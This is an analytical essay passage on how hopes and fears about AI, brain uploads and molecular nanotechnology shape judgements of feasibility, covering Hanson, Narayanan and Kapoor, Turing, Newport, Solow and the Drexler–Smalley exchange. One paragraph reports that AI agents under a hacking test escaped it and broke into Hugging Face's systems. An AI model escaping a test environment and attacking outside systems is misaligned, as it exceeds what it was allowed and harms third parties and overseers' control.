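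Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His assessment may turn out to be fair, since some of the obstacles are already weakening. European rules have allowed one product to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist since 2022, and the number of scans cannot grow forever. But a student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed at least a decade of rising pay in a profession short of staff.

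### Copied workers and falling wages

Some of the most careful reasoning about consequences assumes that the technology can be built. In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy human brains into software before anyone learned to write human-level AI from scratch. The order matters because human skill would still be scarce and valuable when the first uploads arrived.

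Hanson argues that uploads could multiply quickly because a child takes two decades to raise and train, while a copy of a skilled adult can start work at once. Their number can grow as fast as factories can make the hardware and somebody will pay for it. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks its wages would cover the minimum it needs to find life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own hardware.

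Each new copy of a contract lawyer adds to the supply and pushes wages down, but the lawyer has reason to keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest she will accept. Most lawyers might find this repugnant and refuse. A few willing lawyers would still be enough to push the wage down to roughly the lowest that any one of them will accept, provided they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the same person. Copies could also borrow to train for other trades wherever the wage was high enough to repay the loan.

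In Hanson's scenario, the uploads who multiply fastest are capable, willing to work for little, and value life even when it is hard. Lenders seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, these uploads and their values come to dominate the population, and wages approach the cost of keeping an upload running. Total wealth still rises. Ordinary humans lose most of their earnings, but those who own shares or land could become richer without working. Hanson thought governments would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban copying.

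James Hughes, a bioethicist, called the future Hanson described a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and the two argued about it by email in spring 2006. Neither questioned whether uploading was possible. Hughes objected that Hanson had treated democratic politics as an afterthought. He proposed a guaranteed income, limits on copying, and a law reserving at least 30 per cent of an upload's processing time for its own pursuits. He said most people would work to ban uploading if they believed it would lead to Hanson's future.

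Hanson answered that he had made a forecast, not a recommendation. He explained that economists usually begin with a simple model that has little regulation, then add policies to see what changes. He also doubted that policies could change much here. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload and the law sets a minimum wage of $100. An upload who needs 10,000 employees could pay $1 million a year, or could secretly make 10,000 copies of himself, who wouldn't complain, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hughes agreed that this would need global governance, and wanted to find ways to make enforcement cheaper. Hanson thought regulators would struggle to raise wages above ten times the unregulated level.

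They also disagreed about fairness. Hughes wanted to transfer wealth from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him who the poor would be. The members of a family of a million copies might be the poorest individuals alive, while the family as a whole was among the richest. Hughes admitted that this was a serious problem, but said he didn't have to solve it before favouring a roughly equal society. Hanson also thought it was good to create lives worth living, so he saw a serious drawback in raising wages by preventing most uploads from existing. Hughes thought that possible future people have no right to be created.

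Hanson was right that describing an outcome is not the same as endorsing it. But his baseline depends on more political choices than "little regulation" suggests. The law has to enforce loans to copies, recognise each copy as a person who can owe money, and let lenders turn away a whole family of copies when one of them defaults. A society that refused to enforce such debts would have fewer copies and higher wages, without needing inspectors to police copying. The inference from cheap copying to low wages is good economics, but it holds only under certain laws, and Hanson and Hughes said little in their exchange about which ones.

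Hanson's scenario also depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. He wrote that its consequences might no longer apply once human-level AI was available at a competitive price. General-purpose AI is now far ahead of brain emulation, so the scenario may never happen, even if every step of his argument is correct.

### The dispute over "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their view of AI on the gap between capability and effect. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world. They distinguish between developing AI methods, such as a new kind of model, building applications with them, and adopting those applications. Each happens at its own speed, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

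In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they later split adoption into two parts. Individuals learn to use a product, and then organisations and laws change to suit it. Narayanan illustrated the four stages with software in slides for a World Bank talk of the same title. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and software tailored closely to each user would be the final adaptation. The usual historical parallel is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity for decades, while owners simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The gains came when they redesigned the whole building around many small motors.

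Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, citing as evidence the predictions of one of their main opponents, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 he published a description of AI's progress up to 2026. By their account, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but he got the direction of its social effects mostly wrong, which he has conceded. They don't claim to do better themselves, and say AI's social impacts in three to five years are anyone's guess.

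They also warn against mistaking access for use. ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in two months. But almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

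The thesis has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that a long causal chain connects capability with impact, and that people can intervene along it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this almost tautological, and few of their opponents would deny it. The strong form is that the chain takes decades to work through, even if AI learns to improve itself. This could easily be false, and the weak form does little to support it, because many steps can still happen quickly.

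The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues against the strong form. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that makes today's limits irrelevant. It also makes an argument about adoption that doesn't depend on this loop. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts that still used simple statistical tools decades after better methods appeared. The AI Futures Project replies that those tools needed a formal purchase, specialist installation and staff training, whereas a doctor can type a question into a chatbot without asking the hospital. The group argues that because general AI fits into existing jobs much as a new assistant would, the boldest users set the pace of adoption and the most cautious matter much less.

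The group supports this with a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with the other side's 12 per cent. The surveys seem to have counted different things, and neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed what a doctor did.

The organisations most willing to adopt AI may be enough to produce the effects that the AI Futures Project worries about. The Project says adoption matters most among AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If a few such organisations can transform the world, it hardly matters that the average insurance firm is slow to adopt AI, and surveys of ordinary businesses can't settle whether those effects will follow.

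The group also argues that capable AI could speed up its own adoption. People had to learn to use earlier technologies, and to redesign factories for the dynamo, but an AI system can explain itself, rewrite the old software it has to connect to and draft the application to a regulator. The group even suggests that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI are outside the system, and that better technical design cannot remove them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by failing to modernise it are obvious.

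Each side is right about different obstacles. When the obstacle is a shortage of skilled work, such as integrating databases or retraining staff, more capable AI should reduce it. It has less effect on disagreements about who should pay, who is liable or who gives up power, because the parties may already understand the problem. To remove those obstacles, AI would have to persuade people or take the decision away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, so this part of the dispute about consequences is also a dispute about what AI can do.

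### Delays and limits in the 2026 evidence

By 2026 economists could directly measure some of the gaps between a capability and its effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described the work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

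The arithmetic used for radiologists also applies here. An increase of 180 per cent means 2.8 times as much code. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release and that programmers now do it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 of what it was, so a team can make 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the 30 per cent. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team would make only about 1.6 times as many, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

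Whether that ceiling is temporary or permanent depends on the other 64 per cent. If AI learns to test and review software, not just write it, the ceiling will rise, and a forecaster who treated the 30 per cent as fixed will be wrong. Downloads are limited instead by the hours people have to spend on software, so a tenfold increase in new apps could leave total use almost unchanged. Even so, better apps might replace worse ones, and a company's private software may be valuable without anybody downloading it.

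*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared what AI could do in each occupation with what people were using it for. Its measure of theoretical exposure came from a 2023 study that rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Its measure of observed use counted tasks that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude, with more weight for those Claude did with little human help. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94 per cent of tasks were theoretically exposed, and Claude's observed use covered 33 per cent. The paper found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but it found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

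The gap between 94 and 33 does not predict how much further automation will go. The lower figure leaves out people who use other companies' models, so it understates current use. The higher figure counts tasks that AI could speed up, but halving the time a task takes does not by itself eliminate the worker's job. It also rests on judgements made in 2023 about much weaker models, so it may now understate what AI can do.

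The average does not show why tasks go unused. The 2023 study rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory agreed that a language model could speed the task up, but they had not observed Claude doing it. Some clinics may not have connected a model to their records yet, and others may be waiting for a more reliable model, which better engineering could provide. Where the law requires a licensed person to approve the refill, neither time nor a better model will remove that step unless legislators change the law, and they may want a person to remain responsible.

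## Judging what can be built by what would follow

Many factors besides a capability determine its effects, so a belief about one is usually poor evidence about the other. People still use it as evidence. Some dread what a machine would do and conclude that it is impossible. Some assume that nobody needs to worry about a machine if nobody can build it, and others decide that a machine doesn't work because the economy looks unchanged.

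### "It would be dreadful, so it cannot happen"

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made an unusually precise feasibility claim. He described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He then answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One of them, which he named the "heads in the sand" objection, has a single premise:

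- Premise: If machines could think, the consequences would be dreadful.
- Conclusion: Machines cannot think.

Arguing that a technology can't be built because the results would be dreadful is an appeal to consequences, the mistake of treating the good or bad results of a claim being true as evidence about whether it is true. The conclusion follows only if nothing so dreadful can happen. Few people state that premise, but the physicist Robert Millikan came close in 1930, fifteen years before the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. To reassure magazine readers who were afraid of atomic energy, he gave the physical argument that most common elements are stable, but he also told them to sleep in peace because the Creator had "put some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

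Turing thought the argument that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful was itself too flimsy to need refuting. He suggested that people drawn to it needed consolation instead, perhaps from the transmigration of souls. He wrote that the feeling behind it affects most people who think about the question, though they seldom admit it. He thought it was probably strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He also doubted that such people would be interested in any test of whether a machine can think. This suggests that one way to recognise the mistake is to see whether a doubter can describe a demonstration that would change their mind. Someone with technical doubts usually can, but a demonstration wouldn't help someone whose doubt comes from dread, because it wouldn't make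 the outcome less dreadful.

Dread of the consequences had no bearing on how Turing's prediction turned out. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute imitation games with GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona. Interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they chose correctly far less often than Turing had predicted. The result came about 25 years later than he expected.

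"It would be dreadful, so nobody should build it" can be a good argument, because its conclusion is about what people should do, not about whether the technology can be built. People can also mention a frightening consequence without using it as evidence that a technology can't be built. Smalley, for example, reproached Drexler for frightening children, but he also had chemical objections.

Hope can mislead people in the same way as dread. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several of her colleagues expected mind uploading, which would let people escape death, to become possible within their lifetimes. She plotted their predicted dates against their ages and found that most of the dates fell at about the time the forecaster would turn seventy. If the technology came any later, it would probably be too late for them. If their wishes shaped these dates,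 the forecasters were reasoning that uploading would arrive in time because it would be wonderful for them.

Maes's colleagues were a small group, and the pattern may not extend beyond them. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for it in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, comparing each date with how long the forecaster could expect to live. They found no tendency for people to predict AI just before their own deaths. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put AI 15 to 25 years away. An arrival date in that range is soon enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check soon, so these predictions might still reflect wishes of another kind.

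### Experiments on motivated belief

Psychologists have tested whether people's preferences affect their factual beliefs. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people deny a problem when they dislike the usual remedy for it. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about a free-market one, such as new green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22 per cent of Republicans accepted the temperature forecast when the remedy was regulation, and 55 per cent when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to whether Democrats accepted the forecast.

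In another experiment, on violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Motivated doubt therefore doesn't seem to be limited to one party. Campbell and Kay acknowledged that larger samples would give a clearer picture. Their result also has a less damning explanation. A reader who sees a forecast of warming next to a proposed tax may suspect that a campaigner wrote both, and so trust the forecast less. The reader could be wrong to do this, but would be misjudging the source rather than refusing to face bad news.

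*Not My Pandemic* extended the idea to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the material they read emphasised government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the material emphasised market solutions. The result for conservatives repeats the earlier pattern. The result for liberals is weaker evidence for the idea, because authorising a vaccine is a policy question, and people may reasonably let the kind of policy affect their answer.

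A second line of research concerns people's overall feelings about a technology. People who think a technology is very risky tend to think it has few benefits, and those who think it very useful tend to think it safe. Actual risks and benefits don't follow this rule, and a dangerous technology with no benefit would probably have few users. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggested that people judge both risk and benefit from their general feeling about a technology. If so, they should do this more when they have no time to think, and the link between low risk and high benefit did become stronger when the researchers made participants answer quickly.

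In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, for example that nuclear power has large benefits, and measured whether their opinion of the other changed. It generally did. People who learned that a technology was useful also came to see it as safer, though they had read nothing about its safety. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with larger samples and stricter analysis. They again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit for all three technologies they used. However, they did not replicate the finding that telling people a technology has few benefits makes them think it riskier.

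Peter Ditto and Brittany Liu studied how moral judgements affect factual beliefs. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), they asked people whether certain acts were wrong whatever their results, and separately what results they expected. The more strongly people condemned an act, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This held for an imaginary case in which pushing one man in front of a runaway trolley would save several others, and for real controversies such as capital punishment. In the last of the three studies, participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either moral or immoral. The essays contained no information about deterrence, cost or wrongful convictions, but they still changed what readers believed about the good and bad effects of executions.

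None of these experiments asked people whether anyone could build human-level AI, a molecular assembler or a copy of a brain. Campbell and Kay measured how dislike of a policy affects belief in the problem it addresses. Finucane and colleagues measured how one belief about consequences affects another, and Liu and Ditto measured how moral views affect beliefs about consequences. Their results make it plausible that fear or hope also shifts beliefs about feasibility, but the size of any effect is unknown. It might be small among engineers, who have other information to go on, or large among people who know only that a technology sounds frightening.

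The closest experiment on AI is probably Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023). It found that people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality, as more essential to being human. This resembles the wish for human superiority that Turing described. But the participants were changing their view of what matters about humans, which they could do while fully accepting what the machines could do. No well-known study has run a direct test, which would give all readers the same technical evidence about a proposed AI system, tell some that it would cure diseases and others that it would put them out of work, and then ask how likely engineers were to build it.

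### "It cannot be built, so there is nothing to worry about"

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a popular version of this argument in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He reasoned that such machines were far off, so nobody needed to work on the danger yet. That conclusion requires at least two more premises: that people will still have time to prepare once the machines are close, and that all the harm would come from the finished machines and none from attempts to build them.

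Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputed the premise that work on a distant danger can wait. If astronomers found that an asteroid would hit the Earth in fifty years, he wrote, nobody would propose waiting until the last few years to start on a defence. The comparison assumes that the AI danger is as certain as the path of an asteroid, which is part of what Ng doubted. But it does show that a danger can be worth working on now even if it is decades away.

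Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* disputes the premise that all the harm would come from the finished machine. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligence, by which he means AI too capable for people to control, or even whether it is possible. He thinks it would take many more technical innovations, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough.

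Yet Newport wants somebody to intervene at these companies. He argues that people who think the fate of humanity depends on winning a race to superintelligence will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Newport compares the test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

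The Central Intelligence Agency's MKUltra programme is an older example, with less doubt about feasibility. From 1953 the agency looked for drugs and techniques for controlling people's minds, but it never found a reliable one. During the search, its officers gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. One of them, the army scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window days later. A correct prediction in 1953 that mind control would not work would not have made Olson any safer.

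Newport's feasibility claim is weaker than his title. Inventors usually begin without knowing how to build what they have in mind, so the current lack of knowledge doesn't mean that the people trying will fail. One reader commented under the essay that scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen rapidly. That is a reason to be less sure about the "many, many key technical innovations", though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Newport's explanation of the attack is also partly a guess. He says his sources persuaded him that a belief in superintelligence drives the recklessness, but he accepts that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result before selling shares to the public. A company with no interest in superintelligence could be just as careless for money.

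Newport's forecast of harm does depend on feasibility. He predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" because he thinks superintelligence is out of reach. Another reader objected that large numbers of fast, ordinary agents could do immense harm to banks and communications without it. Here too, inferring "no catastrophe" from "no superintelligence" requires the premise that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

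### Doubt as a political tool

A company that wants to avoid regulation can argue that a technology is harmless because it cannot be built. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, considered this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He distinguished doubts about whether anyone will build superintelligence, whether it would be catastrophic, and whether it deserves attention now. He thought most people who expressed such doubts in 2018 were honestly taking part in an intellectual debate, but he worried about what would happen if AI became very profitable and large companies had billions of dollars to lose from regulation.

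Baum's main precedent was tobacco. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was. They could delay regulation for as long as the public thought the question was open, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. "Doubt is our product," an executive wrote in a 1969 memo. Baum expected the same method to work better for superintelligence. Doctors could count deaths from lung cancer, but nobody can observe a machine that doesn't exist yet. A company would also find plenty of sincere sceptics to quote and fund.

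Baum was right that AI companies would come to have large interests at stake, but he did not foresee how many people inside them would publicly warn that superintelligence is coming and could be deadly. Some critics see a commercial motive in these warnings too, because saying that a product may become powerful enough to end the world also advertises its power. Newport doesn't fit Baum's pattern either, since he doubts superintelligence but wants the companies more tightly controlled. Someone's view of whether superintelligence is feasible is therefore a poor guide to which policy they favour or who might be paying them.

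A bad motive does not make a claim false. If an AI company paid someone to argue that superintelligence is impossible, the claim might still be true. Studies comparing smokers with non-smokers showed that the cigarette companies were wrong to deny that smoking causes cancer, and the companies would have been equally wrong if they had been sincere. Motives matter more when people have to take somebody's word. A company that chooses which test results to publish can mislead without stating anything false, so outsiders have good reason to ask for the rest. But if the argument and the data are available, critics can examine them directly. Turing did this with the theological objection to machine intelligence, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul. He suspected that the objection was popular because people want to feel superior to the rest of creation, but he still answered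 it in theological terms.

### "The economy has not changed, so the technology does not work"

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour of work had been growing at only about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, roughly half its earlier rate. Economists called this the productivity paradox. Solow was not claiming that computers didn't work, but his remark lends itself to an argument of that kind:

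- Premise: If the technology worked, productivity would have risen by now.
- Premise: Productivity has not risen.
- Conclusion: The technology does not work.

Unlike the "heads in the sand" objection, this argument is logically valid, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. Missing effects are sometimes evidence that a capability is missing. But the first premise is usually the weak point, because a technology can work well and still have little effect on national statistics for years.

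One reason is that there were not yet enough computers to have the effect people were looking for. Economists estimate what a type of equipment adds to growth by multiplying its share of national income by the rate at which its stock grows. If computers earn 1 per cent of national income and their stock grows by 20 per cent a year, they add 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 percentage points, to annual growth. That is easy to miss when growth varies by more than that from year to year. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computing equipment was still only about 2 per cent of American businesses' stock of buildings and equipment.

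Another reason is that firms have to reorganise, as factories did for the electric motor. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that a firm adopting a new technology spends many hours retraining staff and redesigning its work. Statisticians count those hours as an input but mostly don't count the improved organisation as an output. Measured productivity can therefore dip while the firm is reorganising and rise later, once the improved organisation increases output.

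American productivity growth rose to nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, and economists credit computers with much of the increase. Anybody who had concluded in 1987 that computers didn't work would have been wrong. But growth slowed again after 2004, although computers kept improving. Waiting longer is therefore not a complete answer to weak productivity growth, and the claim that "the gains are still to come" can become an excuse that is impossible to disprove.

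The AI version of the argument became popular in August 2025, when Project NANDA, a group at MIT, published *The GenAI Divide*. Its most quoted finding was that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many commentators took this as evidence that the technology didn't work. The figure came from interviews, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public announcements, and it referred to AI tools built for particular business tasks. About 60 per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had tried one in a pilot project, and 5 per cent had put one into use with a lasting benefit. A large majority of the 95 per cent had therefore never run a pilot. Of all the organisations that had run one, about one in four succeeded.

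*The GenAI Divide* also contains evidence against the popular reading. Only about 40 per cent of the companies had bought a subscription to a general chatbot, but workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs. People don't usually keep using a tool in secret if it doesn't help them. They may be wrong about how much it helps, and their employers may see none of the benefit, but neither would mean that the tool cannot do the task.

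A larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, a 40-hour week would produce the work of 41.5 hours, a gain of just under 4 per cent. Even a very good tool, used so little, could produce a gain that few managers would notice. So although the survey is strong evidence that AI had changed most firms little by then, it is weak evidence about what AI could do.

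Inferring that a technology works because a company has changed is equally risky. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and many people took this as proof that AI could replace them. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people for customer service again. The assistant had handled millions of conversations, so it could clearly do part of the job. But the announcement showed only what Klarna's managers believed about the assistant, and people learned how well it did the rest of the job only after customers had used it for a while.

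## The Drexler–Smalley debate

The argument between Drexler and Smalley over molecular assemblers shows that even experts can mix questions of feasibility with questions of consequences. An assembler is Drexler's name for the device that would position the molecules in molecular manufacturing. Smalley attacked the idea in 2001, and Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003. That December *Chemical & Engineering News*, a magazine for chemists, printed the letter with three more from the exchange. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Rudy Baum (2003) introduced the exchange as a debate about whether assemblers are "physically possible". By the end the two men were also arguing about consequences, including national defence and frightened schoolchildren.

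Drexler and Smalley both wanted the US government to pay for more nanotechnology research. Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) had started his own work in the field. But the book also warned that self-replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth, and Smalley thought that this kind of talk endangered public support for the whole field.

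### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (*Scientific American*, September 2001), Smalley asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never". Hal Finney (2001), who posted excerpts to a mailing list, said they contained nothing new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

Smalley argued that the electrons joining two atoms also respond to every other atom nearby, so a robot arm that inserts one atom disturbs its neighbours. To control the reaction, he said, the robot would need another arm for each of those neighbours. But a reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, only a few atoms wide, and the arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that sticks to an arm may not come off in the right place.

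Smalley's argument shows that a machine cannot work by gripping every atom near a reaction, but it doesn't show that a machine would need to. Chemists make aspirin by controlling the ingredients and the temperature, without holding individual atoms. Stickiness is a problem only if the tool binds what it carries more tightly than the target does, or has no way to break that bond. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed one of Drexler's designs for a tool that would break it. The tool inserts carbon into a strained molecule, turns 90 degrees to break half of the double bond still holding the carbon to the tool, then pulls away to break the other half. Nobody had built the tool, but answering the sticky-fingers objection requires a design of this kind.

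Smalley had once put his objection more narrowly. Forrest Bishop (1997) quoted him as saying that Drexler's mechanical assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre, and that the difficulty was in the cubic nanometre around the reaction. The two men therefore disagreed about a few atoms at the end of the assembler's arm, although "never" sounds like a rejection of the rest of the assembler too.

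The 2001 article was about robots that copy themselves. Smalley assumed that one robot could place up to a billion atoms a second. At that rate, it would need 6 × 10^14 seconds, or about 19 million years, to place the roughly 6 × 10^23 atoms in twelve grams of carbon. A trillion robots could do it in ten minutes, and the obvious way to get a trillion robots is to have them build one another. Self-replication would therefore make assemblers useful, but it also frightened people, which helps explain why it was so hard to discuss the chemistry separately from the fear.

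### From enzymes to factories

Drexler posted his open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he chaired, and sent it to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He accused Smalley of misrepresenting him. His designs move reactive molecules, not individual atoms, and he wrote that they don't need fingers, just as ribosomes don't, nor the proteins called enzymes, which speed up particular reactions in living cells.

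The letter showed that Smalley had refuted a machine that Drexler's technical papers do not propose. Smalley's mistake was partly understandable, because in 1986 Drexler had described assemblers as able to bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", a phrase that the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* still quotes. But the letter did not explain what would steer the molecules into the right reaction. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, but that does not show that a mechanical arm can do the same chemistry.

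Smalley addressed that gap in his reply. He first argued that moving whole molecules would require even more fingers, because each molecule has several atoms to control. Then he granted, for the sake of argument, that an assembler might use something like an enzyme, and asked where it would get one. He asked whether there would be a living cell inside the robot, and how the robot would detect a damaged enzyme or correct a mistake. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that an assembler that used water would share the limits of living things, while one that didn't would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

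This was Smalley's best argument. If someone cites a natural example to show that a machine is possible, it is fair to ask whether the machine would work under the same conditions as the example. His premise was too strong, however. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents if they keep a trace of water. Factories also make silicon crystals and diamond films without any water, so the chemistry of these materials is known. But nobody had a way to do such chemistry at one chosen site after another.

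Drexler answered that his proposal contained no enzymes or roaming robots. He described a computer-controlled factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors would bring molecular parts to small positioning devices, which would join them into larger parts for larger devices to assemble. Spare machinery would take over from broken machinery, as in other well-designed systems.

In ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random, so chemists depend on some sites being more reactive than others. In Drexler's factory a machine would choose the site and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. It would hold the two reacting molecules in the best alignment while their natural vibrations brought them together more than a trillion times a second. Other chemical groups, fixed beside the reactive ones, would do what water or an enzyme does in a cell. Drexler claimed that suitably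 chosen reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

The share of parts that come out perfect depends heavily on that reliability. If a part takes a million reactions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, only about 37 per cent of the parts will be perfect. If the chance is one in a billion, 99.9 per cent will be.

Drexler had said what would replace water and had answered the questions about damage and errors, at least in outline. He referred readers to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 work of exploratory engineering, for the numbers, and said that its analysis had withstood ten years of scrutiny. But no laboratory had tested the analysis, so his claim meant only that he thought nobody had found a serious mistake in it. He did not name any reaction that anyone had carried out in the way he described.

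### "A very, very short list"

In the last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had walked out of a conversation about real chemistry and gone back to his mechanical world. He wrote that you cannot make two molecules react as you want just by pushing them together, any more than you can make a boy and a girl fall in love that way. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and to get the right product they must all stay close to one particular path. An arm controls only a few of those movements. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one.

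Drexler had already said that a designer who gets the wrong product should change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the combinations of conditions and products that work would make up anything but "a very, very short list". He thought that doing better would require a tool much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

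This claim is weaker than "never" but more useful, because chemists can find out how long the list is. A short list might be enough if it covered a useful product and the parts of the machine that makes it. The ribosome makes every protein in the body by repeating one kind of bond, and diamond consists almost entirely of carbon. Smalley didn't discuss this possibility. He went on to claim that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, when the failure showed only that Drexler had no such strategy.

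Relevant experiments already existed. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology, cites one from 2000 in which researchers used the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. In May 2003, a group at Osaka University reported removing a single silicon atom from a surface and putting one back, using only the mechanical force of a tip. Moving single atoms is still far from building a factory. The letters mention research with such microscopes only in passing and discuss none of its results.

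### Frightened children and unilateral disarmament

Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described a talk he had given to about 700 school pupils near Houston. They had written essays beforehand, and he read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

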